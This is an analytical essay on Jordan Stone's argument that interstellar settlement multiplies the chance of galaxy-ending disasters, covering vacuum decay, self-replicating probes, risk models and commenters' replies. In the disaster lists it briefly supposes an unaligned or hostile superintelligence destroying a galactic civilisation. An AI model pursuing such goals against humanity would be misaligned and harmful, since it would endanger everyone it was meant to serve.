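# Jordan Stone's "Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future"

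## What the post claims and where the idea came from

Jordan Stone (2025) argued in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* that settling other star systems would endanger human civilisation rather than protect it. Each settled system adds a place where somebody could start a disaster that spreads to all the others, and with enough systems and time, somebody will. Stone concluded that humanity should not send missions to other stars until it has a form of governance that can prevent such disasters.

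The essay appeared on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, a discussion site for a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. In it, Stone mentions being a PhD student and gives a contact address at the Space Generation Advisory Council, an organisation for students and young professionals in the space sector. The essay's practical conclusion is about governance, but in a reply to one commenter Stone reported being "far more comfortable discussing quantum physics than governance systems".

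Stone argues against the common view that settling space reduces existential risk (x-risk), the risk of destroying humanity's long-term potential, by extinction or otherwise. The usual reasoning is that if an asteroid killed everyone on one planet, people on other planets would survive. Stone agrees that settling space would protect humanity from many dangers, including asteroid impacts, volcanic eruptions and nuclear war, but doesn't consider this a reason to hurry, because almost none of them would leave Earth less habitable than Mars.

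Additional settlements don't serve as a backup if one event can destroy them all. Stone uses the term "galactic x-risk" for an event able to destroy the long-term potential of a spacefaring civilisation of any size. One candidate is vacuum decay, a hypothetical shift of empty space to a lower-energy state, which would spread at close to the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Having more settlements may increase the risk if any of them could trigger such an event.

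Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Some disasters could destroy a civilisation of any size, however many stars it has settled.
2. Settled systems will be independent actors, whose decisions the others do not control, and each adds its own chance of starting such a disaster.
3. Over very long periods and across very many systems, even a tiny chance per system adds up to near certainty.
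4. Preventing this takes a system of governance that travels with the settlers or ahead of them.
5. A single mission may be enough to begin an expansion that then continues by itself, out of reach of any governance set up later.
6. So interstellar travel should wait until that governance exists.

Stone does not number the steps this way. The essay ends with eight "hot takes", one of which is that interstellar travel "should be banned" until humanity has solved both galactic x-risks and galactic governance.

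Stone's essay puts the chance that somebody eventually triggers a galactic x-risk at "effectively 100%", but in the comments Stone said the title's "probably" meant just over 50%. The two figures are compatible if the higher one is conditional on its assumptions that such disasters are physically possible and, as a footnote adds, that no superintelligence (an AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks) has accompanied the settlers to prevent them. The lower figure would then include the chance that one of those assumptions fails, though Stone does not spell this out. Dan Keys, a commenter, distinguished two readings of the title: that more than half of very large, advanced civilisations would wipe themselves out in this way, or that probably almost all of them would. Keys leaned towards accepting the weaker reading, which Keys thought changes little about how to think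 of the future, and rejected the stronger one.

### The history of the post

Stone published the essay on 18 June 2025 under a milder title, "Galactic x-risks: Obstacles to accessing the cosmic Endowment", and changed the title two days later to emphasise the main practical suggestion. On 25 June, Stone posted *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025) on LessWrong, a neighbouring forum with a strong interest in AI, in firmer wording. There, Stone opens by saying that people are "very wrong" to think space colonisation increases long-term security, and writes that governance "needs to be in place" before interstellar colonisation begins, where the EA Forum version has "may need to be".

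On 26 June Toby Tremlett curated the post, which on the EA Forum means selecting it for wider attention. Tremlett thought readers had underrated it, asked for more critical engagement with its conclusions, and added a poll on the title claim. Four commenters whose votes appear beside their reasons all disagreed, at between 50% and 70% of full disagreement. People who comment are not a fair sample of voters, so their votes are weak evidence of opinion across the forum.

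On 2 August Stone posted a link to a discussion of the essay with the economist Robin Hanson, who had taken part in the blog exchange that led to it. In February 2026 Stone added a note at the top of the essay pointing to a shorter version by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog and to Stone's sequel on solutions.

### From solar-system disasters to griefers

That exchange took place over nine days in April 2015. It began with George Dvorsky's *12 Ways Humanity Could Destroy The Entire Solar System* (2015), a light-hearted list on the science and science-fiction site io9. Dvorsky's disasters are accidents, such as a botched attempt to turn Jupiter into a small star, a careless rearrangement of the planets' orbits, or a navigational error while moving the Sun. Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, supplied some of the physics. One example involves strange matter,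 a hypothetical form of matter that might convert ordinary matter on contact. If a planet the size of Mars turned into strange matter over about an hour and gave off only 0.1% of its mass as radiation, it would shine about 42 million times as brightly as the Sun.

In *The end of the worlds*, Sandberg followed up with the more serious question of which threats reach far enough to endanger a civilisation spread over several planets or stars. Sandberg was thinking of the Fermi question, which asks why humanity sees no sign of aliens. One proposed answer is a "Great Filter", an obstacle that stops nearly every civilisation before it spreads through space. Most familiar dangers make poor filters once a civilisation has left its planet, because self-sufficient habitats elsewhere can start a new civilisation.

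Explosions are poor candidates too. If an event releases energy E in all directions, and a target survives any dose below e per unit of area, then the distance at which the target is safe is

r = √(E / 4πe).

Reaching ten times as far therefore takes a hundred times the energy, and sterilising the space between stars takes something on the scale of a supernova. Sandberg worried more about processes that sustain themselves as they travel. Vacuum decay has no limit on its range. Self-replicating machines move more slowly than light, so a civilisation that is early and fast enough might outrun them, but they can pursue those who flee. Sandberg thought the most likely threat to an interplanetary civilisation would have to replicate or sustain itself, cross space, and home in on anyone escaping, and that intelligent design would make it worse.

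Charlie Stross, a science-fiction writer, replied with an essay on "griefers", the online-gaming term for players who enjoy ruining the game for others. Stross imagined a single alien civilisation releasing one von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from material it finds, with instructions to destroy any planet showing signs of technology. This would leave the galaxy empty of spacefaring civilisations for as long as the stars shine. Stone's post quotes Stross's remark that "it only has to happen once" and largely develops that idea, replacing the one alien civilisation among many with one human colony among many.

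The substitution removes a reassurance that Sandberg had offered. A Great Filter has to stop nearly every civilisation, so a mistake that only a few would make can't explain why we see no others. Sandberg could therefore set some disasters aside because civilisations "cannot be expected to reliably do foolish things" with planetary orbits or risky physics. In Stone's argument, it is enough for one settlement out of millions to make such a mistake once.

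Robin Hanson (2015) closed the exchange on 19 April with *Beware general visible prey*. He doubted that griefers could keep a galaxy empty, since some of them would sooner or later try rapid growth instead and fill it. This is a fair reply to Stross on the Fermi question, but the griefers could still kill others first. Hanson himself feared a solar system whose inhabitants can see and reach nearly all of one another's resources, and who prey on each other until nothing is left. In that scenario the danger comes before interstellar travel, and a few hidden ships on their way to other stars could prevent extinction. Stone's recommendation to stay at home would prolong that dangerous period.

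### Torres, Deudney and the argument from conflict

Other writers had already argued that space settlement could make humanity less safe. Stone credits two of them, whose arguments both start from conflict, in a reading list added after publication.

In "Space colonization and suffering risks", published in the journal *Futures* in 2018, Phil Torres expected settlers to diverge into many posthuman species, each with its own politics, religion and culture. Without a common authority, these species would live in the condition that the philosopher Thomas Hobbes described for people without a state, either fighting or in constant fear of one another. If their weapons were powerful enough, the result would be suffering on an astronomical scale.

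Daniel Deudney's *Dark Skies* (2020) argues from geopolitics that expanding into space raises existential risk. Stone, who is recalling the book from memory, says Deudney places the point of no return much closer than another star. In this account, a self-sustaining colony on Mars would drift away from Earth culturally, and Earth would lose control over what it did.

The astronomer Milan Ćirković replied to Torres in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*. Ćirković argues, among other things, that aggression and territoriality come from natural selection, so posthumans who no longer evolve that way would lose these drives. This seems too quick, because Ćirković concedes that divergent goals and ideologies can also cause conflict, but leaves it to Torres to prove that they would lead to war.

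Ćirković's points about logistics are stronger. Ćirković argues that an attacker crossing interstellar space faces enormous delays, while defenders have far better reconnaissance and supply and can destroy anything worth stealing. Plunder also makes little sense when billions of undefended stars are available. Ćirković also objects that Torres treats all space settlement alike. Signals within the solar system take minutes or hours, and signals between neighbouring stars take years or decades, which Ćirković compares to the delays ancient empires faced. Only a civilisation spanning the galaxy or more would face delays long enough to produce some of what Torres predicts.

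Ćirković calculates that a weapon that destroyed the galaxy by pulling the Milky Way's stars apart would need about 6 × 10⁵⁰ joules, equivalent to converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 Sun-like stars into energy. The process would take tens of millions of years.

Much of this does not refute Stone's argument. The energy calculation rules out a bomb that scatters the stars, but a galactic x-risk only has to kill the inhabitants, and a self-sustaining process needs little energy from whoever starts it. Stone's central point also counts against Ćirković's treatment of very small risks. Ćirković invokes an "asteroid test", by which a human-made risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the largest natural risk that humanity cannot avoid, traditionally put at about one in a hundred million per year. That may be a sensible standard for one planet, but if a hundred million systems each ran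 that risk, and any one failure destroyed them all, the expected rate would be one failure a year.

Two of Ćirković's other objections do apply to Stone's post. Ćirković argues that diversity will grow on Earth as well as in space, so anyone who wants to prevent settlement because diversity is dangerous has the same reason to suppress diversity at home, by force if necessary. Stone does not object to diversity itself, but wants a power that no settlement can escape, and admits that the idea has "very authoritarian vibes". Ćirković also points out that if humanity stays at home, it leaves the galaxy to any aliens who expand into it. Stone's practical advice sets this problem aside by assuming that humanity is currently alone.

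The main difference from Torres and Deudney is that Stone's conclusion does not depend on anyone going to war. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* is the basis for Stone's definition of existential risk, made this point in a comment on the day of publication. Ord had long thought that humanity should bind its settlements to a common constitution forbidding hostile acts and advanced weapons, but had not noticed that a galaxy of peaceful, well-coordinated settlements would still multiply the risk of accidents. Ord called this "a more robust and analysable argument than those about space wars". That seems right, because the risk of accidents would remain even if Ćirković were right about posthuman temperament and the difficulty of invasion.

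Stone thinks the most likely trigger is a deliberate act rather than an accident, carried out by someone who wants to end astronomical suffering across the galaxy, but adds that the motive hardly matters once the numbers are large enough. The version of the argument that relies on accidents is cleaner but covers fewer threats, because it works only if physics allows a process that someone could start by mistake and that would then keep spreading with no way to stop it. Ord's example was vacuum decay, but whether the vacuum is unstable at all is, in Ćirković's words, "still the stuff of pure speculation".

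## Which disasters could destroy a whole galactic civilisation

Stone's argument needs at least one disaster that can reach every settled star, wherever it starts. Stone sorts threats by how far they spread. Nuclear war, asteroid impacts and runaway greenhouse warming each ruin only one planet. Supernovae and other stellar explosions can harm several neighbouring star systems. A quasar, which forms when gas pours into the black hole at a galaxy's centre, could produce a wind that strips the atmospheres from planets across the inner galaxy. Stone groups natural and artificial disasters together, because very advanced technology might be able to trigger anything that nature can.

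A civilisation that keeps expanding eventually outgrows any threat with a limited range. A galactic x-risk therefore has to spread by itself or have no limit on its range. Stone admits that the line between galactic x-risks and smaller threats is blurry, since a weapon that can destroy one star system could destroy a galaxy if somebody used it millions of times, for example with self-replicating machines.

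### The main candidates

Stross's griefer probe is the model for the self-replicating machines on Stone's list. Stone adds that such machines might study a target's defences and redesign themselves to beat them. They could eliminate most of the future's value without killing everyone, by destroying most civilisations and preventing new ones. *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (2022) cites estimates that one civilisation's probes could fill the galaxy in between a million and a billion years. However, *Fermi and Lotka* (2018) argues that probes would face the same kinds of hazards as living species and that spreading might be almost as hard for them, though it accepts that some could succeed.

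Strange matter might form when extreme pressure breaks protons and neutrons down into quarks, the particles inside them. Colliding neutron stars may produce it and scatter small droplets of it. If these droplets convert ordinary matter on contact, each planet they hit would release more of them. Stone thinks a very advanced civilisation could probably repel the droplets, perhaps with gravitational waves, but might lose a great deal first. Neutron stars have collided throughout the galaxy's history without turning the galaxy into strange matter, which is some evidence that natural droplets don't spread this way.

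Vacuum decay has a firmer basis in theory. Physics describes the world in terms of fields that fill all of space, and the vacuum is their resting state. That state may be a "false vacuum", stable against small disturbances even though a lower-energy state exists. *Vacuum Decay*, an online write-up of a survey of physicists, compares it to a ball resting in a hollow partway down a hillside. If a small region reached the lower state, it would form a bubble. Converting the inside releases energy, but the bubble's wall costs energy. For a bubble of radius R, where σ is the energy per unit area of the wall and ε is the energy released per unit of volume, the total energy is

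E = 4πR²σ − (4/3)πR³ε.

Volume grows faster than area, so a bubble expands if its radius is larger than R = 2σ/ε and shrinks away if it is smaller. The wall of an expanding bubble would soon move so close to the speed of light that there would be almost no warning.

Vacuum decay could happen by chance, but not soon. Quanta Magazine's *Vacuum of Space to Decay Sooner Than Expected (but Still Not Soon)* (2024) reports that it may come 10,000 times sooner than expected, though that is still extremely far off. The question for Stone's argument is whether somebody could start a bubble on purpose or by mistake. One commenter, Patrick Hoang, wondered whether doing so might unlock infinite energy instead. There is little reason to hope for that. The essay *Destroying the universe* explains that the physicists Coleman and De Luccia found in 1980 that the inside of the bubble would probably collapse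 under its own gravity.

A hostile superintelligence could use any of these methods. Stone thinks it would remain a danger even if a benevolent superintelligence existed elsewhere in the galaxy, especially if the hostile one did not care about its own survival. Superintelligence and vacuum decay are both correlated risks, in which one event destroys every settlement. *Space settlement and the time of perils* quotes Toby Ord's view that unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human ones, and vacuum collapse are "almost completely correlated" across planets.

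The rest of Stone's list is more speculative. Subatomic particles might decay in a chain reaction, time travel might erase a civilisation before it began, somebody might alter the constants of physics, or another universe might collide with this one. The list also includes alien attack and the collapse of a galactic society or the loss of its values. The commenter Sharmake objected that most modern theories of time travel allow only self-consistent histories, which would rule out such a paradox. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, thought societal collapse was too broad a category and noted that it need not start in one place and spread everywhere. Without a more specific mechanism, it doesn't meet Stone's own criterion for the list.

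### Stone's guesses about the ten threats

For each threat, Stone guessed the chance that it is possible and the chance that it would end a galactic civilisation if it were set off. The last column shows the product of the two guesses, which Stone did not calculate.

| Threat | Possible at all | Would end the civilisation | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Self-replicating machines | 100% | 75% | 75% |
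| Strange matter | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| Vacuum decay | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Subatomic particle decay | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Time travel | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Changes to fundamental physics | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Interactions with other universes | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Societal collapse or loss of value | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Artificial superintelligence | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Conflict with aliens | 75% | 90% | 67.5% |

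Stone calls it "extremely likely" that the combined list contains a real and fatal threat, but does not calculate a total. If the ten threats are independent, the chance that at least one is both real and fatal is

1 − (0.25 × 0.84 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.325) ≈ 99.6%.

A few rows account for most of the total. It falls to about 71% without self-replicating machines, superintelligence, aliens and societal collapse, whose outcomes depend more on conflict or politics than on unknown physics. It falls to about 42% if vacuum decay is also excluded.

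Even the 42% depends heavily on placeholder probabilities. Stone assigned 10% to the speculative physics scenarios to express uncertainty, and wrote in a footnote that a conservative figure would be more like 1%. Using 1% for particle decay, time travel, altered constants and other universes reduces the 42% to about 19%, most of which comes from strange matter.

The assumption that the threats are independent is also doubtful. Self-replicating machines, superintelligence and aliens are all much more dangerous if attackers generally beat defenders, so the three guesses are likely to be right or wrong together. If they were perfectly linked, with a joint chance of 80%, the total for all ten threats would still be about 95%, but most of it would depend on one judgement about whether attackers beat defenders. Finnveden also warned against counting vacuum decay twice, once as its own threat and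 again as a weapon for superintelligences or aliens.

Some of the threats have no bearing on whether to settle space. A collision with another universe, for example, would be just as likely if humanity stayed on Earth as if it settled a million star systems.

### Could anyone trigger vacuum decay?

Stone's 50% figure for vacuum decay draws on a survey by Stone and three colleagues. *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (Stone, Saleh and colleagues, 2025) reports answers from 20 of the 105 physicists the team had identified as experts. Of the 20, 85% had published on vacuum decay.

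On average, the respondents gave a 46% chance that the vacuum is metastable, meaning it is a long-lived false vacuum. Their answers fell into three groups. Seven answered between 70% and 95%, mainly because the Standard Model, the prevailing theory of particle physics, predicts metastability. Seven answered between 0% and 10%, many because they doubted that the theory holds at the very high energies involved. The other six chose 50%, often to say that nobody can know.

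The survey then asked whether arbitrarily advanced technology could "reliably" induce decay if the vacuum is metastable. Eleven respondents said there was no chance. Four of them reasoned that if it were possible, it would already have happened, given the universe's long history and extremely hot, dense beginning. Five others answered between 90% and 100%, reasoning that a sufficiently advanced civilisation could do anything the laws of physics allow.

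Stone and colleagues give the average answer to this question as 18.8%, but the individual answers they describe imply a higher average. Five of the 20 answers were at least 90%, one was 50% and one was 10%, so the average must be at least 25.5%. An average of about 27% would fit both these answers and the paper's standard deviation of 42 percentage points. According to *Vacuum Decay*, respondents who had published on the subject and rated their own judgement highly averaged 36.3%, though this was a very small group.

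Multiplying the averages for the two questions gives roughly a 9% to 12% chance that the vacuum is metastable and that technology could reliably make it decay. But even an unreliable method would be enough for Stone's argument if many settlements tried it.

Finnveden pointed out in the comments that Stone's 50% covered only whether vacuum decay is possible in principle, and that the physicists gave a much lower chance of inducing it. Stone replied that the figure was a personal estimate, and that one respondent had argued particularly convincingly that arbitrarily advanced technology can induce anything physics permits. Finnveden countered that physicists can describe a black hole with a mass of 10¹⁰⁰ kilograms, but nobody could build one, because the observable universe contains only about 10⁵³ kilograms. Similarly, a lower-energy vacuum might exist but be impossible to reach.

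Finnveden is right about the general principle, and *Destroying the universe* gives a more specific reason to doubt that decay would be easy to trigger. Triggering it through the Higgs field, which gives particles their mass, would take less than a kilojoule, about the energy needed to lift 100 kilograms by one metre. But many Higgs particles would have to converge on a tiny region in a precisely coordinated wave, and ordinary collisions would create too much debris. Tiny black holes might also trigger decay, though physicists disagree about whether they would help. Producing them with existing accelerator methods would take a machine nearly as long as the radius of the Milky Way.

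The essay still puts the chance that an advanced civilisation could trigger decay at about 25%, combining a 10% chance through the Higgs field with a 16% chance through quantum gravity. Physicists understand quantum gravity so poorly that the 16% is little more than a guess. The essay also weakens the argument that any decay technology could trigger would already have happened naturally. Cosmic rays have produced two-particle collisions far more energetic than those in any human collider, but the many-particle collisions that engineers might attempt have never occurred in nature. Replacing Stone's 50% with 25% lowers the earlier 71% to about 56%.

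### Attack and defence

Self-replicating machines and a hostile superintelligence are both conceivable without new physics. Whether they could destroy a galactic civilisation depends mostly on whether conflict in space gives the lasting advantage to attackers (offence-dominant) or defenders (defence-dominant).

In 2025 Stone expected destructive technology to eventually defeat every defence, arguing that countries take centuries to build but nuclear weapons could destroy any of them within an hour. Stone thought defenders might have the advantage in the short term, perhaps until civilisations could use all the energy of their stars. Stone acknowledged that this was a minority view among the people consulted, and invited counterarguments in a footnote.

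Finnveden, who put the chance of offence dominance below 50%, replied that an attacker must concentrate energy on a very small area to destroy something far away, so a target can protect itself by moving unpredictably. Suppose an attacker fires a laser at a space habitat ten light years away. The attacker sees the habitat as it was ten years ago, and the beam takes another ten years to arrive. If the habitat has changed its velocity by one kilometre per second in an unknown direction, it could be 630 million kilometres from where the attacker expects it, more than four times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) proposes the same defence for spacecraft travelling close to the speed of light.

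This works less well for planets, which can't easily leave their orbits, and it doesn't stop a weapon that can steer. Finnveden thought that an advanced civilisation could watch for self-replicating machines and destroy their weapons before they became too powerful. Finnveden also noted that Stross's scenario is about killing civilisations before they become advanced. The commenter ben.smith similarly expected that a civilisation able to build such machines could also defend against them. Both replies are plausible if the two sides have similar technology and the defenders notice the machines early.

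Sharmake also thought that civilisations could defend themselves against self-replicating machines, and that most of the other threats required shaky assumptions about physics. Stone replied that each threat could probably be disregarded individually, but that together they made a convincing case that at least one or two are possible. That reply is reasonable for unrelated threats from unknown physics, but it doesn't help much with threats that all depend on attackers having the advantage. Sharmake answered that a civilisation with even one Dyson swarm, a vast array of energy collectors around a star, would be nearly impossible to wipe out unless current physics is deeply wrong. Sharmake suggested that the title should refer to "unacknowledged tail risks" instead of probable doom.

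Deterrence might also protect settlements. *MAD with Aliens?* (2013) argues that carrying out a perfect first strike will always be far harder than building weapons that can retaliate. But the paper assumes that civilisations weigh risks against benefits. Stone thinks the most likely motive for an attack is a wish to end all suffering in the galaxy, and the threat of retaliation would not deter somebody who was willing to die for that.

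By February 2026 Stone had become more optimistic about defence. In the sequel, *What to do in a vulnerable universe* (2026), Stone thinks fundamental physics can settle the question in favour of defenders, though how large their advantage would be is uncertain. This matters because a civilisation that spent 90% of its resources on defence would survive but waste most of what it had gained by settling space. Stone now thinks self-replicating spacecraft may be easy to stop, unless somebody releases them in uninhabited space and they have time to grow in power. If Stone is right, the three highest figures in the table's last column are too high, and vacuum decay becomes the most important threat.

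### Could settlers outrun a disaster?

Nobody knows of a defence against vacuum decay, but some settlers might escape it. Jelle Donders suggested in the comments that probes sent in opposite directions at close to the speed of light would separate at nearly twice that speed. A disaster that spreads no faster than light could then never reach them all, and the risk of extinction would fall to zero.

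Dan Keys corrected the physics. Under special relativity, if two probes leave the same point in opposite directions at speeds u and v, their speed relative to each other is

w = (u + v) / (1 + uv/c²).

Two probes travelling in opposite directions at 0.7c each have a relative speed of 1.4c / 1.49, or about 0.94c, so a disaster spreading at the speed of light from one could still reach the other. Keys relied on an answer from OpenAI's o3 model to add that the expansion of the universe would put the probes out of each other's reach after about 20 billion years. Donders accepted the correction and concluded that civilisation might survive only as a thin shell of settlements moving outwards ahead of the destruction.

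A head start would help for a while. If space were not expanding, settlers who left at speed v a time T before a disaster that spreads at the speed of light, c, would stay ahead of it for vT/(c − v) after it began. With a head start of a million years, they would stay ahead for nine million years at 90% of the speed of light, and 99 million years at 99%.

The expansion of the universe can make the escape permanent, because light setting out now will never reach sufficiently distant galaxies. *Destroying the universe* models settlers spreading from galaxy to galaxy at speed v, with each galaxy able to trigger vacuum decay a time T after they arrive. Under its assumptions, the frontier outruns the bubbles if

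v/c > e^(−T/H),

where H, the Hubble time, is roughly 14 billion years. If each galaxy took a million years to trigger decay, the settlers would need to travel at more than 99.99% of the speed of light. At lower speeds, and with enough triggers, the bubbles would eventually destroy almost everything the settlers had built. Even a successful escape would save only the distant frontier, and the home galaxy would still be lost. Self-replicating machines would be easier to outrun if they had to stop and gather material along the way.

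### Threats that nobody has discovered

Stone also argues that the list of ten probably leaves out more than half of all galactic x-risks. An ancient Roman asked to predict the dangers of AI would have lacked the necessary concepts, and people today may be in a similar position. To look for evidence, Stone listed 100 cosmic threats to Earth and plotted them by decade of discovery. The rate of discovery appeared to have passed the peak of a bell curve, but Stone thinks it safer to assume that most galactic x-risks are still unknown.

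The chart doesn't support that assumption. If discoveries followed a symmetrical bell curve and were past its peak, scientists would already have found more than half of the threats. But the chart is also weak evidence that few threats remain. Threats to Earth are an imperfect proxy for threats to a galaxy, and the number of discoveries depends on how many people are looking and what Stone chose to count. In a footnote to the LessWrong version, Stone acknowledges that the recent fall could be a temporary dip in a rising trend.

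The comparison with the Roman is a good reason to expect surprises, but it can't show how many of them will be fatal. New physics could also provide new defences. Hoang suggested that some discoveries may make a civilisation permanently safe, just as others may destroy it. Stone told another commenter that the universe already supports life, so unknown physics is more likely to end humanity than to help it. This is plausible for changes to the laws of nature, but less so for discoveries that could improve detection or shielding.

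In the 2026 sequel, Stone still guesses that at least half of these risks are undiscovered. The four that worry Stone most are vacuum decay, self-replicating spacecraft, faster-than-light travel and "memetic hazards". Faster-than-light travel might allow attacks that nobody could see coming, and memetic hazards are ideas so contagious and harmful that they could bring down civilisations. Stone puts the chance that galactic x-risks are real and able to destroy a galactic civilisation at between 20% and 70%, "depending on the day". This is less confident than the earlier "extremely likely", and it limits the probability of doom from this cause, however many star systems people settle.

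## Why more settled star systems could mean more risk

If at least one of these disasters is possible, the next step in the argument is that somebody will eventually start it. Stone makes the case with a graph adapted from a talk that Toby Ord gave in London in 2025 on forecasting over long periods. Suppose each settled system has a chance p of starting a galactic x-risk in any one century, and that each system's chance is independent of the others. With N systems over T centuries, the chance that at least one of them does so is

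1 − (1 − p)^(N×T).

If p is one in a billion and there are 100 million systems, the chance is about 9.5% in one century, 63% in ten and 99.3% in fifty. A single system with the same p would take a billion centuries, or 100 billion years, to reach 63%.

In the LessWrong version, Stone writes that hundreds of millions of independent systems would be doomed "relatively quickly". Whether that is true depends on p. If p were one in a million billion, the chance of at least one disaster among 100 million systems would take a billion years to reach 63%. If p were one in 10²⁰, the chance would be only 0.01% after ten billion years. Stone's claim that a disaster is inevitable even if each system's chance is extremely low therefore holds only if time is unlimited or p isn't too small. Time is limited, as the commenter Joseph Chu pointed out, because the universe will eventually run out of usable energy.

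The value of p is also unlikely to be fixed. If the most likely motive is a wish to end astronomical suffering, as Stone thinks, p would be lower in a galaxy without such suffering, and could jump in many systems at once when news of such suffering reached them. A larger civilisation would have more places where this suffering might begin, so p could rise with N.

Growth doesn't protect a spacefaring species against vacuum decay, though it is more commonly thought to make a species safer. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) argues that existential threats decrease as such a species grows, because its expansion continues as long as colonies usually launch successful colony ships before they die out. The paper applies this even to machines sent to destroy life across the galaxy, since colonies on the far side would have millions of years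 to improve their technology before the machines arrived. This is a fair point about slow machines that don't improve.

*Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026) comes closer to Stone's position, though it focuses on conflict. Settlers whose ideology and technology have diverged from those of the civilisation that sent them might return after a few million years and wipe it out. The paper argues that this risk grows with time and with the number of separations, and that it would outweigh the astronomical dangers the settlers were trying to escape.

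### Ord's model of backups and shared disasters

Both views can be right, because they concern different disasters. In the comments on Stone's post, Ord explained that protecting against local disasters takes few backups. If each settlement has a 10% chance of failing in a given century, the chance that all n settlements fail in the same century is 0.1ⁿ. Civilisation then has some chance of lasting for ever even if the number of settlements grows only logarithmically, such as two in the tenth century, four in the hundredth, six in the thousandth, and so on.

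Correlated risks instead grow with each new settlement. Ord wrote that if there were 100 billion settled systems, every century they would face 100 billion centuries' worth of any risk that nobody can defend against. Ord thought reducing the risk to 1% per century might not be very hard. Keeping it at 1% across 100 billion systems would mean reducing each system's risk to one in ten trillion, and Ord was less sure that this is possible.

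Ord then combined the two effects in a simple model. Each century, every planet has a chance q of destroying its own civilisation and a chance g of destroying civilisation everywhere. Survivors can resettle the lost planets unless all of them fail in the same century. With n planets, the total risk per century is

1 − (1 − qⁿ)(1 − g)ⁿ,

which is close to qⁿ + ng when both terms are small. Ord set q at 10% and g at one in a million.

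| Planets | All fail separately | One destroys everything | Total risk per century |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10% | 0.0001% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 0.0002% | 1% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 0.0006% | 0.0007% |
| 1,000 | Almost zero | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | Almost zero | 63% | 63% |

With Ord's figures, six planets is the safest number. Ord called the model overly simple and its parameters arbitrary, but the safest number is not very sensitive to g. It would rise only to nine if g were one in a billion. Settling more than six planets adds risk, but a civilisation would need about 105,000 before it was in as much danger as a civilisation with only one.

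Ord doubted that adding people raises the risk in the same way as adding systems. A well-governed system can restrain its most reckless citizens, so doubling its population would not necessarily double the chance that it triggers vacuum decay. But a whole system might decide not to prioritize safety, so doubling the number of independently governed systems could well double the risk. On this view, N is the number of separate governments, and a thousand systems under one effective authority might count as one. Stone also lists population as a risk factor, which would be right if a single person could start a disaster unnoticed.

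### Do the chances really add up?

The formula assumes that p stays constant. If a civilisation keeps getting safer, it may never face anything close to certain doom. Suppose the total risk is 10% in the first century and halves every century after that. The chance of surviving for ever is

0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × … ≈ 81%.

Ord wrote that indefinite survival requires cutting the risk by some constant fraction each century. Cutting it that fast is enough, but the risks only have to add up to a finite total. If the risk in century t were 10% divided by t², the chance of surviving forever would be about 84%. If it were 10% divided by t, disaster would be certain to happen eventually, though a civilisation would have nearly a one in four chance of lasting a million centuries.

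For a growing civilisation, the risk that matters is roughly N × p, the number of settled systems multiplied by the risk from each. If the number of systems doubles every century while each system halves its risk, the total doesn't fall. The galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so filling it would take hundreds of centuries even at the speed of light. Settlers therefore couldn't add billions of places within a small number of centuries, the pace at which Ord thought it would be a huge challenge for safety to keep up. Halving each system's risk 37 times would offset growth from one system to 100 billion. If each system could halve its risk every century, safety would easily outpace settlement.

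Nobody knows whether risk can keep falling like this. New discoveries in physics may make disasters easier to start, and new settlements may be less careful than old ones. A few careless systems would add little to the total risk, but if a constant share of all systems stayed careless, the risk would keep accumulating.

Michael St Jules raised a different problem, which is that the systems' chances all depend on the same unknown facts. Imagine two coins, one with heads on both sides and one fair, where tails means disaster. You don't know which you are flipping. However many times you flip, the chance of ever seeing tails can't be higher than the chance that you have the fair coin. Similarly, if c is the chance that a galactic x-risk is possible at all, the total becomes

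c × [1 − (1 − p)^(N×T)],

which never exceeds c. Vacuum decay is a good example. *Destroying the universe* puts the chance that the vacuum is unstable in this way at around 90%, but considers it probably impossible for even a galactic civilisation to trigger its decay. If nobody can trigger it, adding more settlements makes no difference.

St Jules added that every century without a disaster is evidence of having the safe coin. This evidence could become strong. Suppose a civilisation starts out giving a 50% chance that each system has a one-in-a-billion risk per century and a 50% chance that the risk is zero. After 100 million systems have survived for 50 centuries, it should put the chance that the risk is real at about 0.7%.

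Stone accepted that a long-lived civilisation could become very confident, but said it would need a coin that always lands heads, and asked how it could tell that coin from one that lands heads 99.9999999% of the time. The example above suggests that a large civilisation could tell the two apart, though only by taking the risk, and it still couldn't rule out much smaller risks. But to survive, a civilisation doesn't need to know which coin it has. As Ord noted, the actual probability of disaster has to be extremely low, while confidence that it is low can be much weaker. The uncertainty is more of a problem for people deciding whether to send the first ship, who have no comparable track record to go on.

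Settlements might also stop being independent because they all make the same choices. This correlated behaviour is different from a correlated risk, which is one event that destroys them all. If every system reliably made the same choice about a dangerous experiment, adding more systems would not add more chances for one of them to choose badly. Stone writes in *What to do in a vulnerable universe* that in the extreme case where every system runs the same program, the chance that somebody starts a galactic x-risk would be very close to either 0 or 1.

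OscarD, a commenter, suggested breaking independence in this way, but worried that it could harm liberalism and reduce the diversity of ways in which people might flourish. It could also reduce safety, because settlements with the same weaknesses would tend to fail together and so be worse backups against disasters that would otherwise be local. And making the same choices wouldn't remove bad luck. If 100 million systems each ran an experiment with a one-in-a-billion chance of an accident, the chance of at least one accident would still be 9.5%, however similar the systems were.

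### If aliens exist

Alien civilisations would add to N, and humanity couldn't control how many there were. Stone concludes that if aliens exist, "there is no long-term future", meaning that no galactic civilisation will last for billions of years. Stone's reasoning is that some civilisation will eventually start a disaster, and a bubble of vacuum decay may already be on its way. Stone allows that aliens might coordinate, deter one another or be benevolent, but still considers the risk very high if they emerge and spread independently.

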